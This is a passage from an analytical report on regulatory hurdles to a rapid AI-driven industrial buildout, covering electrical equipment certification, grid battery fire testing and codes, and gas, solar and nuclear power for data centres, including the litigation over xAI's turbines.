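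Applicants cannot get a faster answer by paying more. Based on the fees in OSHA's *Information on Submitting an Application*, a first application for one standard and one site would cost about $31,000 plus travel, if one auditor came for three days. The fees are meant to cover OSHA's full costs, so the agency could in principle hire more staff as applications rose, but the waits suggest that it has not hired fast enough.

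The queue does less harm than these figures suggest, because existing laboratories have many sites. UL has 57, and it can add test chambers at any of them for standards it is already recognised to test to. OSHA also lets laboratories use outside test data under approved programmes. Intertek lists 13 recognised laboratories and another 31 that can test under its headquarters' recognition. Laboratories are also expanding near Asian factories. DEKRA, for example, has asked OSHA to recognise two sites in Shanghai. OSHA is still recognising new sites, including one in Norway in October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026).

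A new kind of product could be harder to certify, because OSHA must accept a test standard before any laboratory can use it for recognised certification. In 2020, UL published UL 3741, which covers ways of protecting firefighters from live solar equipment, but OSHA did not accept it until August 2024 (OSHA, 2024).

During its long wait for OSHA's decision, Intertek certified storage products to the standard under its own mark. Commenters objected, and one counted 113 certificates under this and other standards. OSHA found no misrepresentation because the certificates did not refer to the federal programme (Federal Register, 2025). A local inspector may accept such a mark, but it does not satisfy OSHA's workplace rule.

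### Equipment without a listing

A field evaluation suits a single machine. An engineer from a laboratory or another accepted body visits the site, examines the construction, runs nondestructive electrical tests and applies a label if the machine passes. This typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes days or weeks, including the report. A firm could use it to start running the first unit of a new switchboard while the full listing is still under way.

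Having an engineer evaluate each unit on site works badly for mass production. If each evaluation took a day, 10,000 inverters would take one engineer about 40 years. An engineer on site also cannot determine how 1,000 hours of damp heat would affect a module.

OSHA is more lenient with unfamiliar equipment than the FAA is with unfamiliar aircraft. If no recognised laboratory certifies a kind of equipment, a federal, state or local authority can inspect it against the electrical code instead. A firm with an improved inverter can't use this route, because laboratories already certify inverters, and OSHA's exception for custom-made equipment doesn't cover mass-produced models.

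Utilities have the broadest exemption, because the National Electrical Code does not cover generating and distribution equipment under an electric utility's exclusive control. Utilities follow a separate safety code and write their own purchasing specifications, so the large oil-filled transformers in their substations normally carry no UL listing. The manufacturer tests each transformer to industry standards, and the utility decides whether to accept it. A robot company that built a solar farm for its own factory would not usually count as a utility, but for solar plants of at least 5 megawatts, the National Electrical Code allows an engineering review in place of a listing if no listed or field-labelled product is available.

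Off-grid sites avoid the utility's connection requirements, including proof that the inverter meets IEEE 1547, but they don't automatically avoid the electrical code, which also covers stand-alone systems. To avoid the code, a developer would have to build somewhere that had not adopted it or did not enforce it, and OSHA's rule would still apply if anyone worked there. A remote solar farm maintained only by robots might avoid both the code and OSHA's rule. Until such farms exist, off-grid developers mainly save time on the connection.

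### What listed products have got wrong

Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of listed circuit breakers for American homes from the 1950s to the 1980s. In 1980, its new owner disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings by deception, and a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had committed consumer fraud. Some of the breakers failed to trip when a circuit was overloaded, which can start a fire. Outside testing gave little protection when the manufacturer could manipulate what the testers saw.

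Counterfeiters can avoid the test. In 2007, a US distributor recalled about 64,000 breakers falsely branded Square D. Factory inspections cannot catch copies made elsewhere, so laboratories also check products in the market and register their marks. OSHA polices the laboratories, and withdrew one firm's recognition in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). An automated factory that built its own breakers would face little risk from counterfeits, but would still need to check the parts it bought.

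Some certified products fail even though nobody cheated. In the early 2010s, manufacturers put polyamide backsheets on gigawatts of solar modules that passed their certification tests. Many of the backsheets cracked after a few years outdoors, which can expose people to live parts. The tests had applied heat, damp and ultraviolet light mostly one after another. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reproduced the cracks by applying several stresses together. A fast-growing economy would have installed far more of the faulty modules before the first ones cracked, so it would benefit more from a better test, even if the test took somewhat longer.

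Product tests cannot prevent failures caused by poor installation. Walmart sued Tesla in 2019 after rooftop fires at seven stores with solar panels, and blamed the fires largely on careless installation and maintenance. The companies settled later that year.

German experience suggests that solar equipment can be fairly safe without compulsory listing. A mid-2010s study estimated that about 0.006% of Germany's solar systems had ever caused a fire with serious damage. But most German systems used modules that private laboratories had tested, because customers and lenders wanted certificates. So the low figure is better evidence that testing can be voluntary than that equipment would be safe without it.

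## Grid batteries: fire tests and fire codes

Like a solar inverter, a grid battery needs a listing. In much of the United States, it also needs the local fire authority's approval at every site, because batteries can burn for days and give off explosive gas. A new battery design therefore needs certification there. The maker has to wait for laboratory tests only once, but every buyer then has to wait for a site review.

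### Thermal runaway

Most grid batteries use lithium-ion cells, which makers pack into modules, stack in racks and install in steel containers. A defect, a short circuit or overcharging can make a cell so hot that its materials react and release more heat. These reactions speed up steeply as the temperature rises, while cooling increases only gradually. Somewhere between about 150°C and 250°C, depending on the chemistry, the cell starts to heat itself faster than it can cool, which engineers call thermal runaway. Cutting the power doesn't stop it, and the heat can set off neighbouring cells.

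The cell also releases hydrogen, carbon monoxide and other flammable gases. These burn if they ignite immediately, but can explode if they first collect in a closed space. Cells release roughly half a litre of gas per watt-hour, so a 10-kilowatt-hour module would produce 5 cubic metres. That would fill a tenth of the free space in a typical container, which is about enough for an explosion. A modern container holds several hundred times as much energy as that module.

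An explosion of this kind happened in April 2019 at McMicken, a 2-megawatt battery in Surprise, Arizona, owned by the utility Arizona Public Service. Its walk-in container held 27 racks of cells made with nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC). When cells in one rack overheated, the fire-suppression system released its gas, but this did not cool the cells. Flammable gas built up because the container had no way to vent it. About three hours later, firefighters opened the door and the flammable gas exploded, seriously injuring four of them. The utility's investigators blamed a defect inside a cell, while the cell maker, LG Chem, blamed electrical arcing outside the cell.

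The McMicken battery entered service in 2017, when fire codes had few rules on explosive gas from batteries, so a container without vents could comply. The National Fire Protection Association published the first edition of NFPA 855, its standard for installing energy storage, in late 2019. It required battery rooms and walk-in containers to have either panels that release the blast or equipment that keeps the gas too dilute to explode.

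### From a single cell to a burning container

A US battery design now goes through several layers of testing, which PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists in order.

| Standard | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UL 1642 | Single cells | Test laboratory |
| UL 1973 | Modules and packs | Test laboratory |
| UL 9540 | The complete storage system | Test laboratory, which lists it |
| UL 9540A | How fire spreads through the battery | The laboratory reports; the fire authority uses the results |
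| NFPA 855 | Spacing, explosion control and emergency plans | Local fire authority |

UL 9540A starts with one cell. A technician heats it until it goes into thermal runaway and measures the gas it gives off. At module level, the laboratory finds how many cells must fail before the failure spreads. It then repeats the test on a whole unit, usually a rack, and finally on a mock-up of the installation. Under the first five editions, a maker could stop as soon as the battery met the criteria at one level. Schraiber and Schwalb write in *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing* that makers designed their products to pass at unit level, so they did not need the installation test.

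Some batteries with good UL 9540A results caught fire anyway. ACP's *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a fact sheet from a clean-energy trade association, explains that the test assumed one cell would fail on its own. In 2024, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research body, reviewed the known causes of battery failures and found that most began outside the cells and modules. In some cases, rainwater or leaking coolant caused arcing that damaged many cells at once. The evidence is thin, because only 26 of 81 recorded incidents had enough information to classify, but it is a good reason to test for more than the failure of a single cell.

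In a large-scale burn test, the laboratory sets fire to a battery container, for example with a propane burner, and lets most of its contents burn. Other containers stand around it at the smallest spacing the maker recommends, and the design passes if the fire does not cause thermal runaway in any of them. The Canadian standards body CSA published the first procedure for this test in late 2024 and included it in a broader standard, C800, in 2025. In March 2026, UL added a much more detailed version to the sixth edition of UL 9540A, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

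UL Solutions and CSA Group compete for fire-testing work. UL Solutions' *Installation Codes and Requirements for Energy Storage Systems (ESS)* stresses that UL 9540A is the only fire test method named in NFPA 855, and CSA Group proposed an amendment in 2025 to add C800 (NFPA, 2025). Each test has gaps. C800 describes its burn procedure in two pages, compared with 30 in UL 9540A, but ACP points out that UL 9540A requires little beyond temperature readings. A town worried about toxic smoke would also want gas measurements.

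### What the 2026 edition changed

The 2026 edition of NFPA 855 requires a burn test in addition to the older fire tests. It also requires a hazard analysis for most projects. Earlier editions required one for lithium-ion batteries only above 600 kilowatt-hours, according to Code Red Consultants' *Hazard Mitigation Analysis Updates*. The analysis must examine what would happen if one unit went into thermal runaway, the battery's control system failed, or a critical system such as cooling stopped working.

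Explosion rules have also become stricter since McMicken. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026), panels that vent an explosion no longer count as the main protection. Designers must normally install equipment that stops gas from building up and keeps working during a battery failure, or prove an alternative with full-scale tests.

Like the electrical code, the standard applies only where it has been adopted, and many places still enforce earlier editions (Anthrathodiyil 2026, *NFPA 855*). California began enforcing the 2023 edition in January 2026, and its fire marshal intends to bring in the 2026 edition from July 2027 (GO-Biz, *State Battery Storage Collaborative*). Massachusetts also plans to adopt the 2026 edition. New York has had its own statewide battery rules since January 2026.

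Local officials can ask for more than the standard requires, so a battery maker that has passed every national test may still face another in a particular city. *UL 9540A vs. C800* (El Ouaragli, Conzen and Becker) reports that San Jose's fire department wanted burn tests even for home batteries less than three feet apart, and warned that an ordinary UL 9540A report might not be enough.

### Moss Landing

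The fire at Moss Landing, California, in January 2025 was far larger than McMicken's. Vistra, a Texas power company, had put a 300-megawatt battery with about 100,000 NMC modules inside an old power-plant building. The battery caught fire on 16 January and burned for two days, and officials ordered more than 1,000 people to leave their homes. The fire damaged about 55% of the modules, according to EPA (2026). It flared up again in February.

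In September 2026, roughly 1,200 charged modules that crews had not been able to reach ignited without warning. Becker and Reyes-Velarde (2026) reported in *Moss Landing's burned battery plant is on fire — again* that the county told residents to shelter indoors until later that day. Workers had already removed nearly 40,000 intact batteries. Vistra is paying for the cleanup under EPA's supervision, and the agency expects the work to last until mid-2027, two and a half years after the original fire.

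Soon after the fire, scientists from a nearby marine laboratory measured raised levels of nickel, manganese and cobalt in marsh soil. A later assessment commissioned by Vistra found no unacceptable long-term risk to people or wildlife at the places it sampled outside the plant, according to The Pajaronian. The findings are compatible, since metal can settle on a marsh without reaching a harmful dose, but Vistra has an interest in the assessment's result.

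The state's utilities commission had still not determined the cause of the fire in September 2026, according to KCBX's *Moss Landing battery fire clean-up enters final phase* (2026), so nobody has settled whether the plant met every rule that applied when it opened in 2020. The layout clearly made the fire worse, because about 1,200 megawatt-hours of batteries shared one building. A fire confined to a single container in a field would destroy perhaps 5 megawatt-hours.

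California responded with Senate Bill 283, which took effect in January 2026. According to Energy-Storage.news, the fire authority must inspect and approve each new project covered by the law before it starts commercial operation, at the developer's expense. The law also requires the state fire marshal to consider restricting batteries to outdoor sites or dedicated noncombustible buildings. Canary Media notes that such a rule could effectively ban projects like Moss Landing.

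### Whether stricter codes slowed building

EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database* is the most comprehensive record of fires and other dangerous failures at grid and commercial batteries worldwide. Failures per gigawatt-hour of installed capacity fell by 98% between 2018 and 2024, and by 99% between 2018 and the end of 2025, according to the latest update. EPRI relies largely on news reports and public documents, so it misses some failures. It probably missed more in the early years, when batteries attracted less attention, so the true improvement may be larger.

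EPRI counted 16 grid battery failures in 2018 and 15 in 2023, although the failure rate per gigawatt fell by 97% over those years. The fleet must therefore have grown about 30-fold in five years, a continuous growth rate of almost 0.7 a year. That is close to Binder's 0.8 for the whole growth loop. The industry sustained this growth while makers and fire authorities were tightening their rules.

But the figures are global, and China, which does not use NFPA 855, built much of that capacity, so American figures are a better test. US developers added roughly 10 gigawatts of grid batteries in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and planned about 24 for 2026. California's fleet grew from almost 16 gigawatts in spring 2025 to more than 21 by August 2026, despite the Moss Landing fire. Stricter codes may have slowed some projects, but demand for power and falling prices outweighed any such effect. The 2026 edition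 of NFPA 855 is too new to have affected these numbers much.

EPRI found that 72% of failures occurred within two years of installation, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Growing need for BESS quality control, risk management strategies*. In a fleet that grew at 0.8 a year, about 80% of the batteries would be less than two years old. If the failure rate stopped falling, the number of fires would double with the fleet, about every ten months.

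### Getting a new container approved

Suppose a manufacturer designs a 5-megawatt-hour container around a new cell. Laboratories seldom publish their schedules, so the times below are only illustrative.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Safety tests on cells and packs (UL 1642 and UL 1973) | 10 |
| Fire tests on a cell, then a module (UL 9540A) | 8 |
| Large-scale burn and report | 12 |
| Remaining system tests and factory inspection (UL 9540) | 6 |
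| Total | 36 |

Sunlith Energy's *UL 9540A Test Method* (2025), a supplier's guide, estimates that the unit-level test takes four to eight weeks and costs $25,000 to $60,000. The standard's sixth edition no longer requires this test for most non-residential batteries. The burn test costs far more because it destroys the product. The Chinese manufacturer Sungrow used four containers with a total capacity of 20 megawatt-hours in one test, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion BESS from Fluence, iron-air batteries from Form Energy*. At an assumed $100 per kilowatt-hour, that hardware would be worth $2 million. Spread over 1,000 containers, this adds $2,000 to the cost of each container, which is about $500,000.

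AI and robots could probably shorten this 12-week schedule more than a solar module's, because the fire lasts only hours or days. Most of the time would be spent building the samples, placing sensors, waiting for a test site and writing the report.

Changing the cell supplier means repeating much of the fire testing. Two cells of the same size can give off different amounts of heat and gas, so the laboratory would normally test the new cell and then a module built with it. The manufacturer would also have to burn another container unless the laboratory and the fire authority accepted the old test as representative. They would have good reason to refuse if the new cell stored more energy or released more gas. A manufacturer can limit the delay by testing cells from two suppliers at the start, or by shipping containers with the old cell while the new one is tested.

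Buyers who need batteries immediately can choose from many designs that have already undergone large-scale fire tests. Energy-Storage.news' *Large-Scale Fire Testing (LSFT)* lists products from 12 companies, including BYD, Fluence, Huawei and Wärtsilä, that were tested between 2023 and 2025. Some may need further tests to meet the new edition of UL's standard.

Each site still needs its own review. An engineer checks the burn test results against the expected wind and planned spacing, and the fire authority examines the hazard analysis and emergency plan. Most of this work can happen while the factory builds the containers, so finished batteries need to wait only for the final inspection. If batteries made up 5% of capital and each waited a month, growth would fall from 0.8 to 0.797 a year.

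The EU gives manufacturers more freedom. Its 2023 batteries regulation requires safety tests for stationary storage but lets the maker carry out the assessment and declare conformity. Separate rules on carbon footprint and recycled content will involve a notified body as they take effect, so a battery may eventually need outside approval on those points, though not on fire safety.

### Towns that refuse batteries

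A local moratorium can stop a project even if its batteries have passed their fire tests. The town suspends battery applications while it writes zoning rules, usually for six months or a year, and it can extend the moratorium. Several Long Island towns, including Southampton and Oyster Bay, did this after battery fires elsewhere in New York in 2023. The state's new fire code gives towns consistent safety rules but doesn't take away their zoning powers.

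Product tests cannot settle these disputes or end a moratorium, because residents may accept that a fire is unlikely and still not want to live beside the site. But states can overrule local governments. California lets developers of large batteries apply to the state Energy Commission instead of the county, and a bill to remove this option failed in committee in April 2025. The commission has since approved Darden, then the world's largest planned grid battery, on condition that it follows NFPA 855.

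A moratorium in one town mostly moves the battery to another, since power lines can carry its output. Bans would slow the growth loop more if they spread across whole regions. That could happen even as batteries became safer, because voters are more likely to notice the total number of fires than the rate per gigawatt-hour.

### Safer chemistries and more distance

Most of California's large batteries, unlike Moss Landing's, already stand outdoors in separate containers and use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, according to GO-Biz. LFP cells tolerate more heat than NMC cells before thermal runaway starts, and release less heat once it does. But they still give off flammable gas, which is less likely to ignite immediately and so has more time to build up. Using LFP cells therefore reduces the fire risk more than the explosion risk, and does not exempt a battery from the tests.

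Batteries without lithium can also be dangerous. *UL 9540A Large Scale Testing of Energy Storage Systems* (Barowy, 2019) lists accidents at a sodium-sulphur battery in Japan in 2011 and a lead-acid battery at a Hawaiian wind farm in 2012. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by rusting and un-rusting iron in a water-based liquid, should be much harder to set alight, but Form Energy, which makes them, has still put its design through UL 9540A. Iron-air batteries lose roughly half the energy put into them, so a factory would need more solar panels to get the same energy back.

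A simpler remedy is to place batteries far from other property and from each other. NFPA 855 relaxes some requirements for batteries more than 100 feet from buildings, roads and land where others could build, although the equipment still needs its listing. Wide spacing between containers also makes a burn test easier to pass, and land is cheap in remote places. A gigawatt-hour of storage takes up about 1 hectare with 3 metres between containers and 4 hectares with 10 metres. Both areas are small compared with the roughly 400 hectares that a solar farm would need to fill that battery every day.

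## Power for the buildout without new reactors

Gas turbines, gas engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries can all power new factories and data centres without the licence that a reactor needs. No US authority approves the design of most gas-fuelled generators before a firm switches one on. But turbine makers have sold their output years ahead, and a plant that burns gas needs an air permit for its site.

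### How much electricity the buildout needs

Data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, equivalent to a constant 114 gigawatts (GW) and roughly double what they use now. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this projection to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which assumed that governments keep to their stated policies.

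The biggest AI sites already need about as much power as a large reactor produces. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis first among operating sites, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* tracks 21 large American AI sites, planned at 0.6 to 5 gigawatts each. Their completed capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 gigawatts.

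Binder finds that in an industrial explosion, US electricity output would double about four years after full automation and again two years later. The US now generates about 500 GW on average, so the first doubling alone would add more than four times the power that the IEA projects all the world's data centres will use in 2030.

### Who approves each machine

The IEA supplies the turbine figures in this table. The others are rough estimates for 2026.

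| Source | Who checks the machine in the US | Wait for delivery | Cost per kilowatt | Factory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines (300 MW) | Nobody before use; the owner tests the exhaust on site | Five years or more | $1,450 | 50–60 GW a year for all sizes |
| Small gas turbines (50 MW) | Nobody before use; the owner tests the exhaust on site | One to three years, less if rented | $2,500 | Included above, plus rebuilt jet engines |
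| Gas piston engines | The maker may get an EPA emissions certificate; otherwise the owner tests | One to three years | $1,000–2,000 | Several GW a year |
| Fuel cells | A test laboratory lists them | Months | About $3,000 | About 2 GW a year at the largest maker |
| Solar with batteries | A test laboratory lists both | Months | $6,000–8,500 for constant supply | 1,000 GW of modules and 3,000 GWh of cells a year |

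US federal rules limit a turbine's emissions, but the owner can normally run it for up to 180 days before testing the exhaust. The EU classes turbines as machinery, and the maker usually declares conformity, although a notified body may have to check the pressure parts. Large grid plants add a boiler that uses the turbine's waste heat to make steam for a second turbine. In most US states, an authorised inspector must approve each of these boilers during manufacture.

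Piston engines are smaller, at 2 to 20 megawatts each, and factories can build them much as they build ship and truck engines. Diesel engines face a stricter rule than gas engines, because most diesel generators, which data centres keep for backup, need an EPA emissions certificate before sale. This is a form of type approval, since one certificate covers a whole engine family for a model year, but many certified engines are already on the market.

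Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They release very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, which makes an air permit much easier to get. The electrical code calls for them to be listed, as it does for solar modules and inverters. Their main limit is manufacturing capacity, since Bloom Energy, the largest maker, planned to reach only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

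Turbines are also scarce. To supply another 500 GW in four years, US firms would need about 140 GW of new turbines a year, two and a half times what the leading makers can produce for the whole world. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are single crystals of nickel alloy, and only a few foundries can cast them. Robots could build more foundries, but this would take time, as would expanding production of the mirrors in lithography tools.

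Solar factories are closer to the necessary size. Supplying the same 500 GW around the clock would take roughly 750 GW of modules and 2,100 GWh of batteries a year. The world's factories can already make that much, though most are in China and US tariffs make their products expensive.

### Jet engines on the ground

Many small turbines are converted aircraft engines. The LM6000, a common model of about 50 megawatts, shares its core with the engine of the Boeing 767. The core compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a shaft, which turns a fan in an aircraft and a generator in a power plant. Some firms also rebuild engines from retired airliners to generate power.

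A ground turbine needs no aviation certificate because US law defines an aircraft engine as one that is used, or intended to be used, to propel an aircraft. To certify an engine for flight, its maker must show, among other things, that the engine can take in birds safely, contain a broken blade and pass a 150-hour endurance test. When a turbine fails on the ground, the owner loses power and pays for repairs, but no passengers are at risk.

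Boom Supersonic, a US company developing a supersonic airliner, has used this difference to sell engines early. In December 2025 it announced a 42-megawatt ground turbine that shares most of its parts with the airliner's engine, and an order for 29 of them from the data-centre developer Crusoe. It planned to start deliveries in 2027, probably years before the FAA could certify the engine for passenger flights. Running these turbines could also help Boom find faults in the aircraft version.

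### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 without waiting for a full grid connection. The IEA puts the site's gas turbines at more than 400 megawatts, which the company scaled back once a 150-megawatt connection was ready. xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no air permit in its first year. In July 2025, the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them, with a capacity of 247 megawatts.

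The company then repeated the approach just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, says xAI installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

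In January 2026, EPA issued new emission standards for turbines, with a looser limit for temporary units, which can stay at one site for up to two years. The standards do not exempt a turbine from permits just because it is on a trailer. A month later, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reported from aerial images that xAI was still defying EPA's rules.

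The NAACP sued xAI over pollution in April, and the Justice Department tried to stop the case. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the lawsuit but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October, Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

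The turbines needed no certification and were running within months, but the site still needed a permit. None of this litigation concerns the turbines' design.

The possible fines may not deter a company in a hurry. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for a single continuous one, while a data centre that uses 495 megawatts would cost about $17 billion at the server prices in Binder's model. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a year's penalties could exceed $1.2 billion, which would be a stronger deterrent. The court could also order xAI to install pollution controls.

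xAI could have applied for a simpler state permit at Southaven if it had fitted catalysts to the turbines' exhaust and the plant's other pollutants had also stayed below the federal limit. A new plant of this kind normally needs the strictest type of federal air permit if it could emit 250 tons of a major pollutant a year, and the authority has up to a year to decide. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Catalysts can remove roughly 90% of that, leaving about 170 tons.

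### One gigawatt from gas

Suppose a company needs a constant gigawatt for a new data centre and cannot wait for the grid. Twenty turbines of 50 megawatts would be just enough if they never stopped. But if each is available 95% of the time, all 20 will be running only 36% of the time. With 28 turbines, the site would be short of power for about three minutes a year, as long as the failures are independent. Those turbines would total 1.4 GW, near the low end of the 1.3 to 1.7 GW that the IEA recommends. At $2,500 per kilowatt, they would cost $3.5 billion.

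At 40% efficiency, the turbines would burn about 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, or 0.2% of US production. Each year, the fuel would cost $300 million at the IEA's price of $4 per million British thermal units, and the plant would emit about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a single pipeline supplied the gas, a fault in it could stop every turbine at once, so the owner might also need to store liquid fuel.

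The plant would also need some batteries to cover sudden jumps in demand. In one case the IEA describes, the demand of a block of AI computers rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a converted jet engine takes about five minutes to reach full power from a standing start.

On-site gas power is expensive and can be slow to build. The IEA calculates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour with less reliable turbines, which are available 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 for grid power in Texas. Its satellite survey of 50 GW of planned on-site plants found that work had not started on 75% of the capacity in February 2026. The agency warns that building on-site may not get a firm power any sooner than waiting for a grid connection.

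### One gigawatt from the sun

A constant gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and losses in the batteries raise this to about 26. In the deserts of the US Southwest, a kilowatt of panels that turn to follow the sun produces about 4.4 kilowatt-hours on a typical winter day. The company would therefore need

26 million kWh ÷ 4.4 kWh per kW ≈ 6 million kW

or 6 GW of panels. That is 10 million panels of 600 watts each, on about 120 square kilometres of land. To supply the site for the 16 hours when the sun is low or down, it would need about 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries, or 3,400 containers of 5 megawatt-hours. At $1,000 per kilowatt of panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour of storage, the whole plant would cost about $8.5 billion.

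Masdar is building a plant of almost this size in Abu Dhabi. It plans to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027 with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, at a cost of about $6 billion.

Studies of similar systems reach broadly the same result. Ember, an energy think tank, calculated in 2025 that 6 GW of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries near Las Vegas could meet 97% of a constant 1 GW demand at $104 per megawatt-hour. In 2024, analysts from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, studied off-grid solar for data centres. They put the cost at $109 per megawatt-hour with 90% of the power from solar and the rest from gas, compared with $86 for gas alone. They estimated that a project would take about two years, and found enough suitable land in the Southwest for more than 1,000 GW. Paces and Scale Microgrids sell services to such projects, so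 the two-year estimate may be optimistic.

In both studies, power falls short during long cloudy spells. A site that cannot shut down needs enough turbines or engines to carry its full load, even if they run for only a few days a year. Backup generators that run 10% of the time emit about a tenth as much as ones that run constantly, which makes an air permit easier to get, but the company must still buy them while supply is short. Piston engines suit this role because they are cheaper than small turbines and start quickly.

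Solar also costs $5 billion more than gas up front in this example and saves $300 million a year in fuel, so it would take about 17 years to recover the difference. Owners can accept that in a slow-growing economy, but in one that doubles every year or two, they would usually do better to build the cheaper plant and spend the $5 billion on more machines.

### How the power source changes growth

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the maximum growth rate for different sources of power. For every source except fossil fuels, the calculation assumes that the source supplies the whole grid and that everything that now burns fuel runs on electricity instead. It uses projected 2030 costs and leaves out construction delays.

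| Power source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Nuclear power allows slightly faster growth than solar with batteries, and the gap could be wider because the solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which would not last through a night. If each further hour of storage needed as much capital as each of the first four, 16 hours would reduce growth to about 0.22 a year, a doubling every three years. That extrapolation is crude and probably too pessimistic, since storage prices are falling quickly and some factories could slow down at night instead of buying batteries.

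Construction time slows growth less with solar than with nuclear power. Suppose that power plants make up a fifth of all capital, that a reactor takes six years to build and a solar farm one, and that materials arrive on average halfway through construction. The formula for a delay at one link gives a fall in the nuclear economy's growth from 0.50 to 0.36. With solar and four hours of batteries, growth falls only from 0.45 to 0.43. Licensing time would widen the gap if firms had to commit materials before getting the licence.

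The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* favours solar over nuclear for the same reason. It estimates 1.15 a year for an economy without equipment for human workers, assuming the present mix of fuels, but only 0.48 if that economy runs entirely on solar power. Better solar technology could eventually close the gap. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels, built to last one year instead of 25, that could take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it. The system relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and each new panel design would need its own listing in the US.

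### Reactors on order

Data-centre companies' plans for small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA, which expects the first commercial units to start around 2030. Some of the earliest nuclear power for data centres will come from old reactors, which need no new design.

| Project | Capacity | Planned first power |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart, for Microsoft | 835 MW | 2027 |
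| TerraPower's first plant, in Wyoming | 345 MW | About 2030 |
| Oklo's reactors in Ohio, for Meta | Up to 1.2 GW | 2030 at the earliest |
| Up to eight TerraPower reactors, for Meta | About 2.8 GW | 2032 at the earliest |

The dates for new designs are probably too early. The two reactors at Vogtle started about seven years late, although their design already had NRC certification. The first plants with new designs are more likely to start in the early to middle 2030s. This is consistent with *The Rise of AI* from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US think tank that expects nuclear power to matter more after 2030. The paper expects gas turbines and engines to dominate for the next two to five years and considers new reactors feasible in five to ten.

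Even if companies built all 45 GW, the reactors would produce about 40 GW on average. The solar panels installed worldwide in 2025 produce roughly 100 GW on average. New reactors could therefore contribute little to the first doubling of electricity, however quickly the NRC approved them.

### When reactors would stop being optional

Climate change is the clearest reason to limit gas. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the economy grew tenfold and emissions grew in proportion, less than three years of emissions at that level would use up the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. A government that took this seriously would have to stop the growth of fossil power within the economy's first few doublings. Solar, wind and batteries could replace fossil power without reactors, but growth would be slower.

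Burning gas would do intolerable damage to the climate before supplies ran out. Humanity has used only about 16% of recoverable gas, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that geology would not limit gas use until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Oil would run short after the economy had roughly doubled. Local gas shortages could appear much sooner. The National Center for Energy Analytics calculates that AI alone would require 10% to 20% more US gas production, just as new export terminals add about the same demand.

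Solar panels need about 120 square kilometres to supply a constant gigawatt, while a reactor needs only a few. Panels for the first 500 GW would cover an area about the size of West Virginia, or less than 1% of US land. Binder's design could produce about 6,000 terawatts, over 300 times present energy use, if it covered all the world's land. People would object long before that, but if they allowed panels on 3% of the land, energy use could still grow tenfold. That would take about eight years at Binder's pace, counting the slow first doubling. Firms that wanted reactors by then would have to start licensing and building them early, but the loop could expand in the meantime.

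Reliable supply matters most for AI computers. At Binder's prices, a server and its share of the data centre cost about $35,000 per kilowatt, at least four times as much as the solar plant that would power them. Owners would therefore rather pay for backup than leave the chips idle. An unstaffed machine shop could slow down during a cloudy week at little cost, but an aluminium smelter needs steady power to keep the metal in its cells from freezing.

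Whether the buildout can do without new reactors depends largely on location. In Germany, solar panels produce several times less power in December than in June, so batteries that last one night would be of little use. Northern Europe and Japan would have to rely on wind, imported fuel and power, or reactors, and slow reactor licensing could hold back their growth. Developers in sunnier places such as Texas or Abu Dhabi could keep building in the meantime. China could build both solar and reactors, since it already makes most of the world's solar panels and often completes a reactor in five or six years.

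## Freight: self-certified trucks and the place of aircraft

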